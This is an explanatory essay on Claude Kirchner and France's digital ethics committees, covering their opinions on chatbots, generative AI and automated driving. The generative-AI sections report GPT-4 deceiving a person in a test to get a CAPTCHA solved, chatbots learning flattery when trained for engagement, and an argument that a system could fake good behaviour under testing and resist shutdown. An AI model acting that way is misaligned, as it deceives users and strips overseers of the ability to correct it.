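# Claude Kirchner and France's national digital ethics committee on AI

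## Claude Kirchner and the creation of the committee

Claude Kirchner is a French computer scientist and the president of the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), which advises France on the ethics of artificial intelligence and other digital technology. He is research director emeritus at Inria, the national research institute for computer science. From December 2019 he directed the CCNEN's predecessor, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), which the government started as a trial. Between May 2020 and April 2026 the two committees issued ten numbered opinions on subjects including chatbots, automated driving and brain-machine interfaces.

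An opinion (*avis*) is not binding. A working group drafts it and the full committee votes on it, so the source for Kirchner's own views is what he has written or said under his own name.

The digital ethics committee was modelled on the national advisory ethics committee for the life sciences and health (CCNE), which dates from 1983. The CCNE hosted the pilot committee, lent it staff, and still co-signs opinions on questions involving both medicine and computing.

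### From term rewriting to research ethics

Kirchner's research field is term rewriting, a branch of logic and computer science that treats computation as the replacement of one expression by another, step by step, according to fixed rules. Addition makes a small example. Write 0 for zero and s(x) for the number that comes after x, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two rules then define addition completely:

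- x + 0 → x
- x + s(y) → s(x + y)

The computation of 2 + 1 starts from s(s(0)) + s(0). The second rule applies, with x = s(s(0)) and y = 0, and gives s(s(s(0)) + 0). The expression inside the outer s is now a number plus zero, so the first rule applies and leaves s(s(s(0))), which is 3. The computation stops because no rule applies to this result.

The theory is about whether a set of rules always behaves this well. One property is termination, which means that every computation ends. The two rules above have it because each use of the second rule reduces the number on the right by one until it reaches zero. Adding a third rule, x + y → y + x, breaks termination even though the rule is true in arithmetic, because 2 + 1 becomes 1 + 2, which becomes 2 + 1, and so on for ever. The other property is confluence, which means that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. In (1 + 0) + (0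 + 1), a machine can start with either bracket, and with the two original rules it gets 2 both ways. If a set of rules has both properties, every expression has exactly one final value, and a machine can check whether two expressions are equal under the rules by computing both and comparing the results.

Results of this kind help programmers prove that software does what it should. CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), the press release on his appointment, describes his research more broadly, as work on the logical and semantic foundations of robust, reliable and secure systems, with applications to cybersecurity. According to the release, he was the first director of Inria's Bordeaux centre (2008-2010), then Inria's general delegate for research and transfer (2010-2014). He chaired Inria's ethics committee, COERLE, from 2012 to 2018, sat on the CCNE from 2017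 to 2023, and chaired CERNA, a research ethics commission shared by several institutions, from 2018 to 2020.

Kirchner came to ethics quite early, through the running of a research institute. In *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a book by members of the pilot committee, edited by Kirchner, Éric Germain and Catherine Tessier, the computer scientist Max Dauchet writes that the national research centre CNRS and Inria began parallel studies on the ethics of digital research in 2010. Joseph Mariani coordinated the CNRS study and Kirchner the Inria one. The dates are not certain, since Kirchner (2020), in *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, a talk to other national ethics councils, put the joint presentation of the two reports in January 2009. Both studies concluded that computing should follow the same path as the life sciences. Rather than each create a committee,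 the two institutions shared one, CERNA, within Allistene, an alliance of French public research bodies. CERNA started work in October 2012, and COERLE followed at Inria that December.

COERLE is an operational committee that assesses the legal and ethical risks of particular research projects at one institute, while CERNA took up general questions for the whole research community. Dauchet, who chaired CERNA for six years, admits that its members had great trouble producing opinions at first, because the subjects had a small audience and were vaguely defined. CERNA had more success with its public study days. About a dozen of them drew a thousand participants in total, and a growing number came from companies, public administration, associations and the press.

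The national committee owed much to CERNA. Many CERNA members, including Kirchner, joined it. CERNA had copied its mission from the CCNE, so researchers had already tried out the idea of a bioethics committee for computing for several years. According to CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), the pilot committee's group on chatbots built on CERNA's work on the subject up to 2019. COERLE's legacy is harder to trace in the documents, beyond the experience Kirchner gained in six years as its chair.

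There is also a looser intellectual link. In his chapter of the 2022 book, Kirchner starts from the observation that human beings and digital systems both process information, and argues that people should question and keep control of how the two combine. This view recognisably draws on a career spent studying what information processing is. That link alone would not have been enough to get him the post, but by 2019 he also chaired the researchers' commission and sat on the bioethics committee, and the new body was meant to bring their two fields together.

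### The Prime Minister's letter

Jean-François Delfraissy, a physician who became president of the CCNE in January 2017, wanted digital expertise among its members from the start. In September 2018 the CCNE offered to help set up a separate committee for digital ethics in its opinion 129. The mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani had emphasized ethics in his report on artificial intelligence the same year. In July 2019 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Delfraissy to go ahead.

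The mission letter, which CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2019-2020* (2021) quotes, gave the pilot three tasks: to write on the ethical issues of digital science and its uses, to help train and inform people about them, and to prepare its own permanent successor. It also contained three formal requests for an opinion (*saisines*), on chatbots, autonomous vehicles, and artificial intelligence in medical diagnosis. The founding press release of December 2019 outlined the issues in each. For chatbots, the issues were what happens to the data they collect and whether they might carry out strategies of influence. For vehicles, they were the balance between automation and human control and the division of responsibility among manufacturer, insurer and user. For diagnosis, they included the risk a doctor runs by not following an algorithm's advice.

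The committee held its first plenary meeting on 4 December 2019. Its 27 members were computer scientists and roboticists from universities and companies, philosophers, lawyers, physicians, an economist, a historian, a member of parliament and a member of the data protection authority (CNIL). Five of them, including Kirchner and Delfraissy, also sat on the CCNE. The members were volunteers, and the committee had few resources: two offices in the CCNE's building, help from the CCNE's administrative staff, a share of the CCNE's budget and, from June 2020, one full-time writer on loan from Inria.

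The procedure follows the CCNE's. A public authority refers a question, or the committee takes one up itself. A working group, which can bring in outsiders, holds hearings and writes a draft. The plenary assembly, which meets monthly, debates the draft, sends it back if necessary, and votes on it. For narrower or more urgent matters, the committee can publish a press release or a monitoring bulletin (*bulletin de veille*) instead. Joint opinions with the CCNE require a mixed working group, with one rapporteur from each committee, and a separate vote by each committee. On health data platforms, the CCNE voted on 16 February 2023 and the pilot committee twelve days later.

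### A first test in the pandemic

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, when the committee was three and a half months old. A week later, the members decided on their own initiative to examine the ethics of digital technology in the health crisis. In their first bulletin, published two weeks after that decision, on 7 April, they acknowledged that ethical reflection takes time but wrote that the crisis raised questions that could not wait.

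Half of it made practical recommendations on solidarity. The committee asked telephone companies to lift the limits on cheap subscriptions during the crisis, and public services to keep staff available by telephone for people who could not manage online. It wanted care homes to appoint someone to mediate video calls between residents and their families, with the resident's prior consent. It also asked that, after the crisis, digital platforms delete the data of volunteers and the people they had helped.

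The other half dealt with digital tracking, and here the reasoning is more interesting. The committee listed ten possible sources of data, among them phone location, proximity between phones, street cameras, bank cards, electricity consumption and connected thermometers. It then compared compulsory with voluntary tracking. Compulsion reaches more people, but it can defeat its own purpose, since those who object may simply disconnect when they go out. A voluntary scheme depends on consent, and social pressure or "nudging" can empty consent of its meaning. The members did not reject either kind outright. They set conditions:

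- free and informed consent, if the scheme is voluntary;
- a strictly limited legal duration, with automatic switch-off at the end and no automatic renewal;
- as little data as the purpose requires, with storage on the device where possible;
- public certification and audit of the applications;
- a way for people to report an error, get an answer and seek redress.

Duration worried them particularly. History offers many examples, they noted, of exceptional measures that governments prolonged until they became ordinary law.

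On 30 April the ministers for health and for digital affairs, Olivier Véran and Cédric O, asked for an opinion on the tools that would accompany the end of lockdown. The committee responded with its first numbered opinion on 14 May, three days after the lockdown had ended. It covered contact-tracing applications and two state information systems, SI-DEP and Contact Covid, used to record cases and trace their contacts. The members accepted that such tools could help, but only as one part of a wider health strategy. They asked for continued trials while the tools were in use, audits by trusted third parties, and a single committee to follow all the tracing tools together. They also pointed out that combining a system that handles anonymised data with one that handles names makes confidentiality harder to guarantee.

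The members disagreed on some points, and the CCNE printed some of their exchanges. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, feared that people would get used to looking to technology for part of the answer and would do the same in the next crisis, whatever its nature. Gwendal Le Grand stressed that a list of everyone a person has met is a serious intrusion that only another constitutional principle, the protection of health, could justify. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist, thought protecting lives mattered more than protecting privacy, but doubted that the applications would work. Laure Coulombel thought the whole discussion focused on the tool and neglected people's health. None of this disagreement appears in the list of recommendations.

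The committee published two more bulletins on 21 July. One, on telemedicine, listed seventeen points for vigilance. The other, on false information, distinguished disinformation, which people spread to deceive, do public harm or make money, from misinformation, which people pass on in good faith. The committee observed that during lockdown the large platforms had relied more heavily on automatic moderation, partly because their human moderators could not safely handle such material from home. Without people to correct the machines' mistakes, the risk to freedom of expression grew. The members asked for a quick return to human supervision, openness about the criteria the algorithms use, and a warning to users when a message has already spread very widely. They thought an independent authority that included scientists and associations, rather than the state alone, should control how platforms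 moderate.

The effect of this advice is difficult to establish. In November 2020 Kirchner summed up seven months of work for his foreign colleagues as "Good impacts but can (should!) be better". He named no measure that the government or a platform had changed, and he was judging his own committee. Even a match between advice and policy would not prove that the committee had influenced the policy. Contact tracing in France did rest on consent, but one member, Jeany Jean-Baptiste, pointed this out during the committee's own discussion, so the members may have endorsed a choice that the government had already made. It seems that the committee could produce careful work at short notice, but that its influence on decisions remains unproven.

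The effort also delayed the opinions on the Prime Minister's three subjects until 2021 or later. The one on medical diagnosis came in November 2022, more than three years after the letter.

### The permanent committee

Making the pilot committee permanent took longer than planned. The committee was due to submit its proposal to the president of the CCNE in May 2021. In a manifesto in the 2022 book, its members wrote that a permanent and independent committee was urgently needed. The decree creating the permanent committee is dated 23 May 2024. In a statement that month, the CCNE (2024) thanked Kirchner and the pilot's members and announced that it and the digital ethics committee would write joint opinions.

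CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) sets out the main terms. The new committee has a president and twenty members, with equal numbers of men and women, who serve three-year terms, renewable once. It can take up subjects on its own initiative, and the President of the Republic, members of the government, universities and foundations of recognised public benefit, among others, can refer questions to it. It depends on the CCNE for administration and money, as the pilot did. Although the committee is called permanent, the decree creates it for five years, according to CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*.

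A good part of that time went by before the committee could work. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner only in February 2025, for three years, renewable once. The members had to wait for Ministère de l’Économie's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025), more than fifteen months after the founding decree. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) gives the names and who put each of them forward:

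- **Government ministers** proposed seven: Raja Chatila (education), Éric Germain (internal security), Alexei Grinbaum (digital affairs), Sylvie Joseph (labour), Brigitte Seroussi (health), Catherine Tessier (research) and Célia Zolynski (culture).
- **Research and higher education** proposed six: Francis Bach (Academy of Sciences), Annabelle Collin (CNRS), Nicolas Curien (Academy of Technologies), Ons Jelassi (the conference of *grandes écoles*), Yassine Lakhnech (France Universités) and Mireille Régnier (Inria), who also chairs COERLE.
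- **Other public bodies** proposed five: Emmanuel Didier (CCNE), Fabien Tarissan (CNIL), Serena Villata (the national council on AI and digital technology), Yannick Meneceur (the Defender of Rights) and Marianne Tordeux-Bitker (the Economic, Social and Environmental Council).
- **The two highest courts** each named one directly: Jean-Luc Sauron (Conseil d'État) and Sandrine Zientara (Cour de cassation).

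Ministers therefore had a say over about a third of the seats. CCNEN states that the members are unpaid and independent of whoever proposed them. Six of the twenty had sat on the pilot committee from its early days, and ministers had proposed five of those six. A seventh, Didier, had been a rapporteur for the bulletin on false information. This continuity, with Kirchner also in the chair, helps to explain why the new committee could publish a substantial opinion seven months after its members took their seats.

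The joint working group behind that opinion, CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), dates from June 2024, when the new committee existed in law but had no members. The table lists the opinion with the nine from the pilot, but leaves out unnumbered texts such as the declaration on young people and social media that CCNE (2026) released in February.

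| No. | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital tools for the end of lockdown | 14 May 2020 |
| 2 | Automated driving | 2021 |
| 3 | Chatbots | Late 2021 |
| 4 | AI in medical diagnosis (with the CCNE, its no. 141) | 24 November 2022; published 2023 |
| 5 | Health data platforms (with the CCNE, its no. 143) | 28 February 2023 |
| 6 | Retroactive name changes in digital scientific documents | 26 June 2023 |
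| 7 | Generative AI | 30 June 2023 |
| 8 | Facial, postural and behavioural recognition | 20 November 2023 |
| 9 | Metaverses (immersive virtual worlds) | 29 February 2024 |
| 10 | Brain-machine interfaces and other digital neurotechnologies (with the CCNE, its no. 150) | Published 7 April 2026 |

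## The committee on chatbots and generative AI

The pilot committee adopted its opinion on chatbots by a unanimous vote of the members present on 15 September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most commercial chatbots still followed scripts written by their developers, but CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) already discussed language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in detail. Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum led the working group, which did not include Kirchner.

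### Why disclosure is not enough

The committee began its argument with people's habit of crediting anything that speaks to them with thought, will and feeling, a habit it traced back to the oracles of antiquity. In computing, the habit goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions, and users slipped into treating the exchange as a human conversation. The committee considered this projection of human traits spontaneous and unavoidable. It usually passes quickly, but it can last, and a name, a voice or a manner of speaking makes it stronger.

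Telling users that they are talking to a machine helps them control the effect but doesn't end it, because some people become emotionally involved with a chatbot even when they know what it is. The evidence was mostly examples. The committee admitted that scientific studies were scarce and that the 96 replies to its public consultation, which were polarised, were not representative. Even so, a few such users are enough to show that disclosure can fail, though how often it fails was still an open question in 2021.

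Finally, a chatbot can't be responsible for what it says, so human beings have to be. The committee named four responsible parties: the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and tunes the learning, and the manufacturer who puts the product on the market. How much responsibility each bears depends on the case, but developers and manufacturers always bear some, while users incur it through malicious or inappropriate use. The committee feared that if people held chatbots themselves responsible, society could end up with uncontrollable agents that obey none of its norms.

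The committee made thirteen recommendations, most of them addressed to manufacturers and public authorities, and added ten design principles for developers and eleven research questions. One recommendation is that people must be told clearly when they are talking to a chatbot, in a form and at a time that suit the situation. Since disclosure is not enough, manufacturers must also limit how far they personify the product, and developers should use emotion detection and simulated empathy only in proportion to the purpose. The committee did not want to remove all human traits from chatbots. A "virtual nurse" may rely on projection to get patients to follow a treatment, and the members thought a chatbot that could never say "I" was as problematic as one that said it freely. This is sensible, but it gives manufacturers no way of knowing how much personification is too much.

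To examine manipulation, the committee imagined a chatbot that refuses to order a fast-food meal because the user hasn't exercised, and asked whether it should explain its reasons or lie and blame the restaurant's supplies. The members thought that a nudge, a discreet push that leaves a person's options open, is not necessarily wrong, but that deception infringes the user's autonomy even in a good cause. They concluded that manufacturers must disclose any intended capacity to influence behaviour, obtain consent and let users withdraw it at any time. Manufacturers must also try to prevent malicious manipulation and give users a way to report it.

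A nudge works partly because people don't notice it. Someone who consented to nudges last month may not notice one today, just as someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine may forget it in conversation. The committee had asked in its questionnaire whether informed consent still makes sense when a chatbot nudges, and the recommendation doesn't really settle that question.

The members also saw that a chatbot might become manipulative without anyone intending it. Developers often measure a chatbot's success by how long people keep talking, and they can train it by rewarding whatever prolongs the conversation. CNPEN warned that if users tend to respond to insults, the chatbot could learn to insult them. Training would reinforce flattery in the same way if it kept people talking.

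The committee recommended that public authorities assess and regulate chatbots in toys with regard to children's linguistic, emotional and cultural development. It saw both benefits and dangers for vulnerable people, a group in which it included minors and people with disabilities or mental disorders. A machine can repeat an instruction to an autistic child many times without losing patience, and some patients confide more easily in a chatbot because they don't feel judged. Because this ease can lead to misplaced trust, medical chatbots must discourage excessive trust and make it impossible to confuse them with a qualified physician. Designers of chatbots that read bodily data such as heart rate must study the risk of dependency.

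### Two deadbots

A deadbot is a chatbot built to imitate the way a dead person spoke or wrote. The committee described two different cases. A young Canadian man used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. He knew it was a chatbot, yet it seemed to him that it perceived emotions and found the right sentence at the right time. In Japan, a 2018 project offered bereaved families a humanoid robot with a 3D-printed mask of the dead person's face. The robot replayed speech and gestures recorded in advance, said only sentences the person had spoken, and stopped after 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

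The committee distinguishes deadbots from photographs and recordings because deadbots produce new sentences. These are only sentences the dead person could have said, but they have a real effect on the mourner. The dead also can't withdraw their consent, so unless the law intervenes, the decision rests entirely with the user.

Recommendation 11 asks the legislator to regulate deadbots, but only after a broad public debate, and the committee left open the possibility of a ban. Recommendation 12 lists what the rules should cover. The committee did not apply its list to the two cases, but the results would be roughly these:

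| Rule | The GPT-3 chatbot | The 49-day robot |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the dead person | Proof that she agreed in her lifetime, or a law on who may decide for her | Consent to use after death, and not only to the recording |
| Data | Limits on which of her messages the service may take and reuse | The same limits for the recordings and the mask |
| Operating time | An end date | Already fixed |
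| Vocabulary | Limits on what the chatbot may say in her voice | Little to add, since the robot only replays |
| Name | A decision on whether it may use hers | The same decision |
| Conditions of use | Who may use it, and with what protection for their mental health | The same |

The robot's design satisfies two of the six items. However, the 49 days come from Japanese custom, and the committee proposed no figure for France. Consent is the hardest item for the chatbot to satisfy, because heirs do not inherit personal data under French law.

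Responsibility is also harder to divide in the Canadian case. The young man was the user and, because he supplied the texts, to some extent a trainer. A Californian computer scientist had built the service on OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI eventually intervened by restricting the scientist's access to the model, so a private company decided a question that the committee wanted a legislator to decide.

Nobody knew whether deadbots help or harm people in mourning. The committee suggested that they might do harm when, after a run of familiar lines, the chatbot produces something out of character and the mourner wonders whether it was a mistake or a message. This is plausible, but the members had no data on how often it happens.

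### Truth, meaning and watermarks

On 20 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot asked the committee for an opinion on generative AI. The members adopted CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) on 30 June. Raja Chatila joined Devillers and Grinbaum as rapporteur, and this time Kirchner belonged to the working group.

A large language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns from a very large body of text which tokens tend to occur together. The committee concluded that such a system processes numbers without understanding what words mean to people, and that readers supply all the meaning themselves. The system can therefore easily make errors. In one exchange the committee reproduced, Google's LaMDA correctly answered that Yuri Gagarin had not landed on the Moon, but a few lines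 later its output credited him with bringing back lunar rock. Warnings at the bottom of the screen don't help much, since users may ignore them and the underlying model gives no sources to check. The committee asked designers to use good training data, chosen by explicit criteria (C3), and to let users adjust how random the output is (C10). Its recommendations on design and research are marked C, and those on governance are marked G.

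Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a system of this kind understands anything. The committee's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer. Its conclusion about reliability is weaker, because a proof can be correct whether or not its producer understood it.

The members added that people project knowledge, emotions and moral qualities onto these systems. They asked providers for filters and controls to reduce this (C7), and for a watermark that would let readers tell machine text from human text (C6). They also called for a legal duty to insert the watermark (G4). A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. For example, the system might secretly favour half of its vocabulary at each step. A human text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 from the favoured half, give or take 7. If a text of that length contains 150, it almost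 certainly came from the machine, and a program that can identify the favoured tokens can detect this.

The committee acknowledged that a watermark must both survive attempts to erase it and be readable by any checking software, and that nobody yet knew how to reconcile the two. It favoured releasing models openly, but did not discuss the fact that anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can often switch this kind of watermark off.

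### Three technical claims

Both opinions make the same mistake about transformers, the type of neural network behind these models. In 2021 the committee wrote that transformers learn regularities "without regard for the word order", and it repeated this in French in 2023. This is true of one component, the attention mechanism, which computes a new vector for each token i as a weighted sum, y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j. If the weights a_ij depend only on which tokens are involved, the sum is the same in any order, and "dog" gets the same vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog".

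For this reason, Vaswani and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, added to each token's vector a second vector that depends on its position. The committee cites their paper and, a few lines after the mistake, explains that GPT models learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, which would make little sense if order didn't matter. None of the recommendations depends on the error. But the committee, which had several AI researchers among its members and was meant in part to inform the public, approved the text containing it in two plenary votes.

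CNPEN's second claim, made in 2023, was that models larger than the existing ones might not perform better. It pointed out that Google had given PaLM-2 fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its predecessor. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The causes of this progress include extra computing power, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before an answer, and the leading companies rarely publish parameter counts. CNPEN's doubt may therefore have been reasonable if it applied only to the number of parameters, but a minister who read it as a sign that performance was levelling off would have been badly misled.

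The doubt also fits poorly with what the committee wrote about emergent behaviour in the same opinion, meaning abilities that small models lack and larger ones show. The committee stated that these abilities appear only in very large models and cited Schaeffer and colleagues' *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) in support, although the paper challenges that idea. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the models, and that the underlying skill may have improved smoothly. If a task counts as solved only when ten tokens in a row are right, a model that gets each token right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while one that is right nine times in ten succeeds about 35% of the time.

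The committee's practical advice holds up better, because even smooth progress can surprise the people who build a model. The committee's example was GPT-4, which in a test presented itself as visually impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. The members called this an illusion of lying. They asked designers to study such behaviour before release, possibly with an independent team that attacks the model to find its faults, and to publish the results with the model (C8).

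### Open release and the duties of model makers

The committee was convinced that openness benefits language models. When a company such as Meta releases a model, outside researchers can evaluate it and find security flaws faster, and competition increases. The members noted that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of disinformation, and that others replicated it within about six months. They compared the dilemma of whether to release a model to the one posed by biology research that could serve both medicine and weapons.

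The committee's conditions for open release are that designers be aware of the risks of misuse and that explicit criteria of transparency and evaluation apply (G6). Awareness is a weak condition, because nobody can measure it or recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. The GPT-2 episode shows that secrecy may delay access by only a few months, but that delay may still be worthwhile if defenders can use it.

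The members were stricter about commercial products. They wanted European law to classify generative AI systems as high-risk, along with foundation models placed on the market (G7). Foundation models are large general models on which others build applications. Models released openly and non-commercially would not be classified as high-risk, but would still be subject to transparency and evaluation requirements. Those who supply the models and those who deploy applications built on them would be legally responsible (G8).

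Other recommendations encourage caution through studies before schools adopt the technology (G5), a control agency (G3), public tests for bias (C5) and a measure of environmental impact (G12). Under C2, however, designers should not restrict a model beyond what proven risks justify, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons". It's not obvious how a designer should reconcile this with the filters in C7, or with the point about emergent behaviour, whose risks are by definition not yet proven.

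### Artificial general intelligence and loss of control

The committee treated artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across the board, mainly as rhetoric. It argued that people have made sense of new technology since the nineteenth century through stark oppositions such as salvation and apocalypse, and that the leaders of OpenAI and Google continue this tradition when they announce such an intelligence. In the committee's view, these announcements feed hope and fear, draw attention away from concrete problems toward a goal it called unattainable, and strengthen the companies' bargaining position on regulation. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, the committee held that the real ethical problem is that our power to act through technology grows faster than our ability to foresee the consequences.

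A month before the vote, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits the committee's suspicion. They also included Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) later set out their reasons in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*.

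The argument for putting loss of control first begins with companies' attempts to build systems that plan and act on their own, better than people do. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to an evaluator, and nobody can yet verify what goal a system has acquired. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal. A capable one might also behave well while being tested. If it then escaped human control, people might not get another chance to correct the mistake, so even a modest probability of this would justify precautions.

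That argument doesn't require a machine to understand words or be a moral agent, because a program that only calculates can still select the actions that keep it running. The committee's main point about machines therefore doesn't refute it. Neither does the point about companies' motives, since a claim can be useful to a company and also true. The committee gave no argument for the word "unattainable", which looks much harder to defend in late 2026 than it did in 2023. It heard from officials, Google, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the national computing agency, but from nobody known for defending the opposite view.

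In the committee's defense, ministers have limited attention, and false information and emotional dependence were already harming people. Testing models before release would also serve both camps. But the committee's use of Jonas is awkward, because it adopted his diagnosis and left out his rule that when the stakes are extreme, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one.

### European law and the report of November 2026

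The EU AI Act was still a draft when the committee wrote. Article 50 of the text adopted in 2024 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, except where this is obvious or in certain law enforcement uses. This requirement is close to the committee's recommendation on disclosure. The article also requires machine-readable marking of synthetic text, images and sound, by methods that are as robust and interoperable as is technically feasible, which is nearly what the committee had asked of watermarks. The adopted text sets 2 August 2026 as the article's date of application. The Act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerability due to age or disability, but only where they distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

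The legislators chose differently on foundation models and did not class them all as high-risk. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Documentation duties are lighter for many open models. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also run adversarial tests, reduce risks and report incidents. The Act's preamble lists unintended problems of control, a risk the committee had set aside, among the dangers to consider.

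In February 2026, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the national council on AI and digital technology (CIANum) to form a commission on generative AI and vulnerability. Two psychiatrists, Amine Benyamina and Raphaël Gaillard, chaired it with the computer scientist Serena Villata. The nine members held 55 hearings and delivered their report on 10 November, according to Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026). Villata and another member, Célia Zolynski, had been in the working group on chatbots in 2021. In the CNRS interview *IA : tous vulnérables*, Villata describes her work on the two ethics committees as part of the same line of research.

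The report by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum) closely resembles the committee's 2021 work on chatbots. It describes emotional attachment to AI as a one-sided projection and devotes a section to AI toys. There is more evidence than in 2021, though not all of it is solid. *Protéger sans empêcher*, the council's presentation of the report, cites MIT researchers for the claim that writing with a chatbot reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. The figure seems to come from Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of 54 people that measured electrical connectivity in the brain during essay writing, not the ability to think.

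The remedies have changed more than the diagnosis. In 2021 the committee relied heavily on informing users, obtaining their consent and asking them to be vigilant. The 2026 commission holds that users and the people around them should not bear the burden of protection. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) reports that the commission's 18 recommendations include strict limits, from the design stage, on excessive flattery and human likeness, so that companies can't exploit psychological weakness for profit. The CNRS summary goes further and refers to removing all affective bias, which the 2021 committee, with its virtual nurse, would probably have thought excessive.

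The commission also wants a multidisciplinary risk assessment before any generative AI system for the general public goes on the market. The Act requires such an assessment for high-risk systems, which do not normally include ordinary consumer chatbots. The committee's recommendation G7 would have classified these chatbots as high-risk.

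## The committee on automated driving, medical diagnosis and facial recognition

Besides chatbots, the committee studied systems that steer cars, point to tumours or pick faces out of a crowd. In three opinions on these systems, it concluded, as it had for chatbots, that humans must make the decisions and answer for the results. This is hard to put into practice when the machine is faster than the person overseeing it and usually right.

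### Automated driving

The CNPEN members present unanimously adopted *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) on 7 April 2021. Its rapporteurs were Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the aerospace laboratory ONERA. Kirchner was not in the working group.

The quotation marks in the title are deliberate. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it carries out its tasks without human help once programmed, whereas a person's autonomy is the ability to set goals and choose freely. The committee feared people would confuse the two and think a car's users could shed their responsibility. It asked public authorities to write "automated driving vehicle" in regulations. This request was partly successful. In his talk *Présentation de la stratégie nationale de développement de la mobilité routière automatisée* (2021), Xavier Delache, a transport ministry official, listed the change of wording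 among the early responses to the opinion. The committee also objected to *délégation de conduite* (delegated driving), because people delegate decisions to other people. The objection failed at once, since an ordinance issued a week after the vote has the term in its title.

CNPEN considered it unproven that automated driving would prevent the deaths that drunk, tired or careless drivers cause, although this is the usual argument for automation. Companies did not publish how their systems worked or where they failed, and most planned deployments were in places with few accidents, such as reserved areas and low-speed zones. The committee asked manufacturers for realistic simulations and for trials on a representative scale.

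The following calculation, which is not the committee's, illustrates that scale. Suppose human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres. Over 600 million kilometres they would cause 3 deaths on average, and the chance of no deaths would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An automated fleet therefore has to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is no worse. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 950 million. A thousand cars driving 200 kilometres a day would take more than eight years to cover 600 million kilometres, and each major software change would make the earlier kilometres less relevant. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation with the American death rate and got 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres.

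Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they allow an earlier comparison of safety. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. That is good evidence for one service in a few American cities, although most of the researchers work for Waymo. It is weak evidence about deaths alone, because at the rate assumed above human drivers would cause only about half a death in 56.7 million miles. The committee's doubt was fair in 2021, but it no longer holds for every system.

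On technical robustness, the committee wanted strict verification of any machine learning in critical functions, where failure could be catastrophic. It ruled out learning while the car is in use, because the car's behaviour could become unpredictable. After a failure, the car should continue in a reduced mode, hand control to the user or stop safely. The committee also considered attacks. In one experiment, researchers fooled a sign-recognition system by showing a speed limit on an advertising screen for a fraction of a second.

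In one example, the committee describes a Tesla's collision with a white lorry in 2016 as the first fatal accident involving a vehicle in automated driving mode. This confuses who was driving, because by the committee's own definitions Tesla's Autopilot was driver assistance, which leaves the driver in charge.

The French rules on liability depend on this distinction. An annex to the opinion summarises the ordinance of 14 April 2021, which allocates criminal liability as follows:

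| Situation | Who is liable |
|---|---|
| A driver is on board and the system is on, working within its conditions of use | The manufacturer, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| The driver takes back control, fails to do so when the transition period ends, or ignores police orders | The driver |
| Nobody drives on board and a remote operator can intervene | The service's organiser or operator; the remote operator answers for their own actions and failures to act |

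The last row is the most troubling because the law can hold someone liable for failing to do a job that the committee thought people might do badly. The committee warned that a remote operator may have nothing to do for hours and lose concentration, then face several incidents at once without having followed any of them. It still asked that operators of shared vehicles be able to take over at any time, as far as feasible. Elish (2019) named this liability problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

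Compensation is simpler. Under a 1985 law, the *loi Badinter*, victims can claim from the vehicle's driver or keeper, who must have insurance. According to the annex, the insurer would pay first and then pursue whoever it thinks is at fault, such as the manufacturer or a software company.

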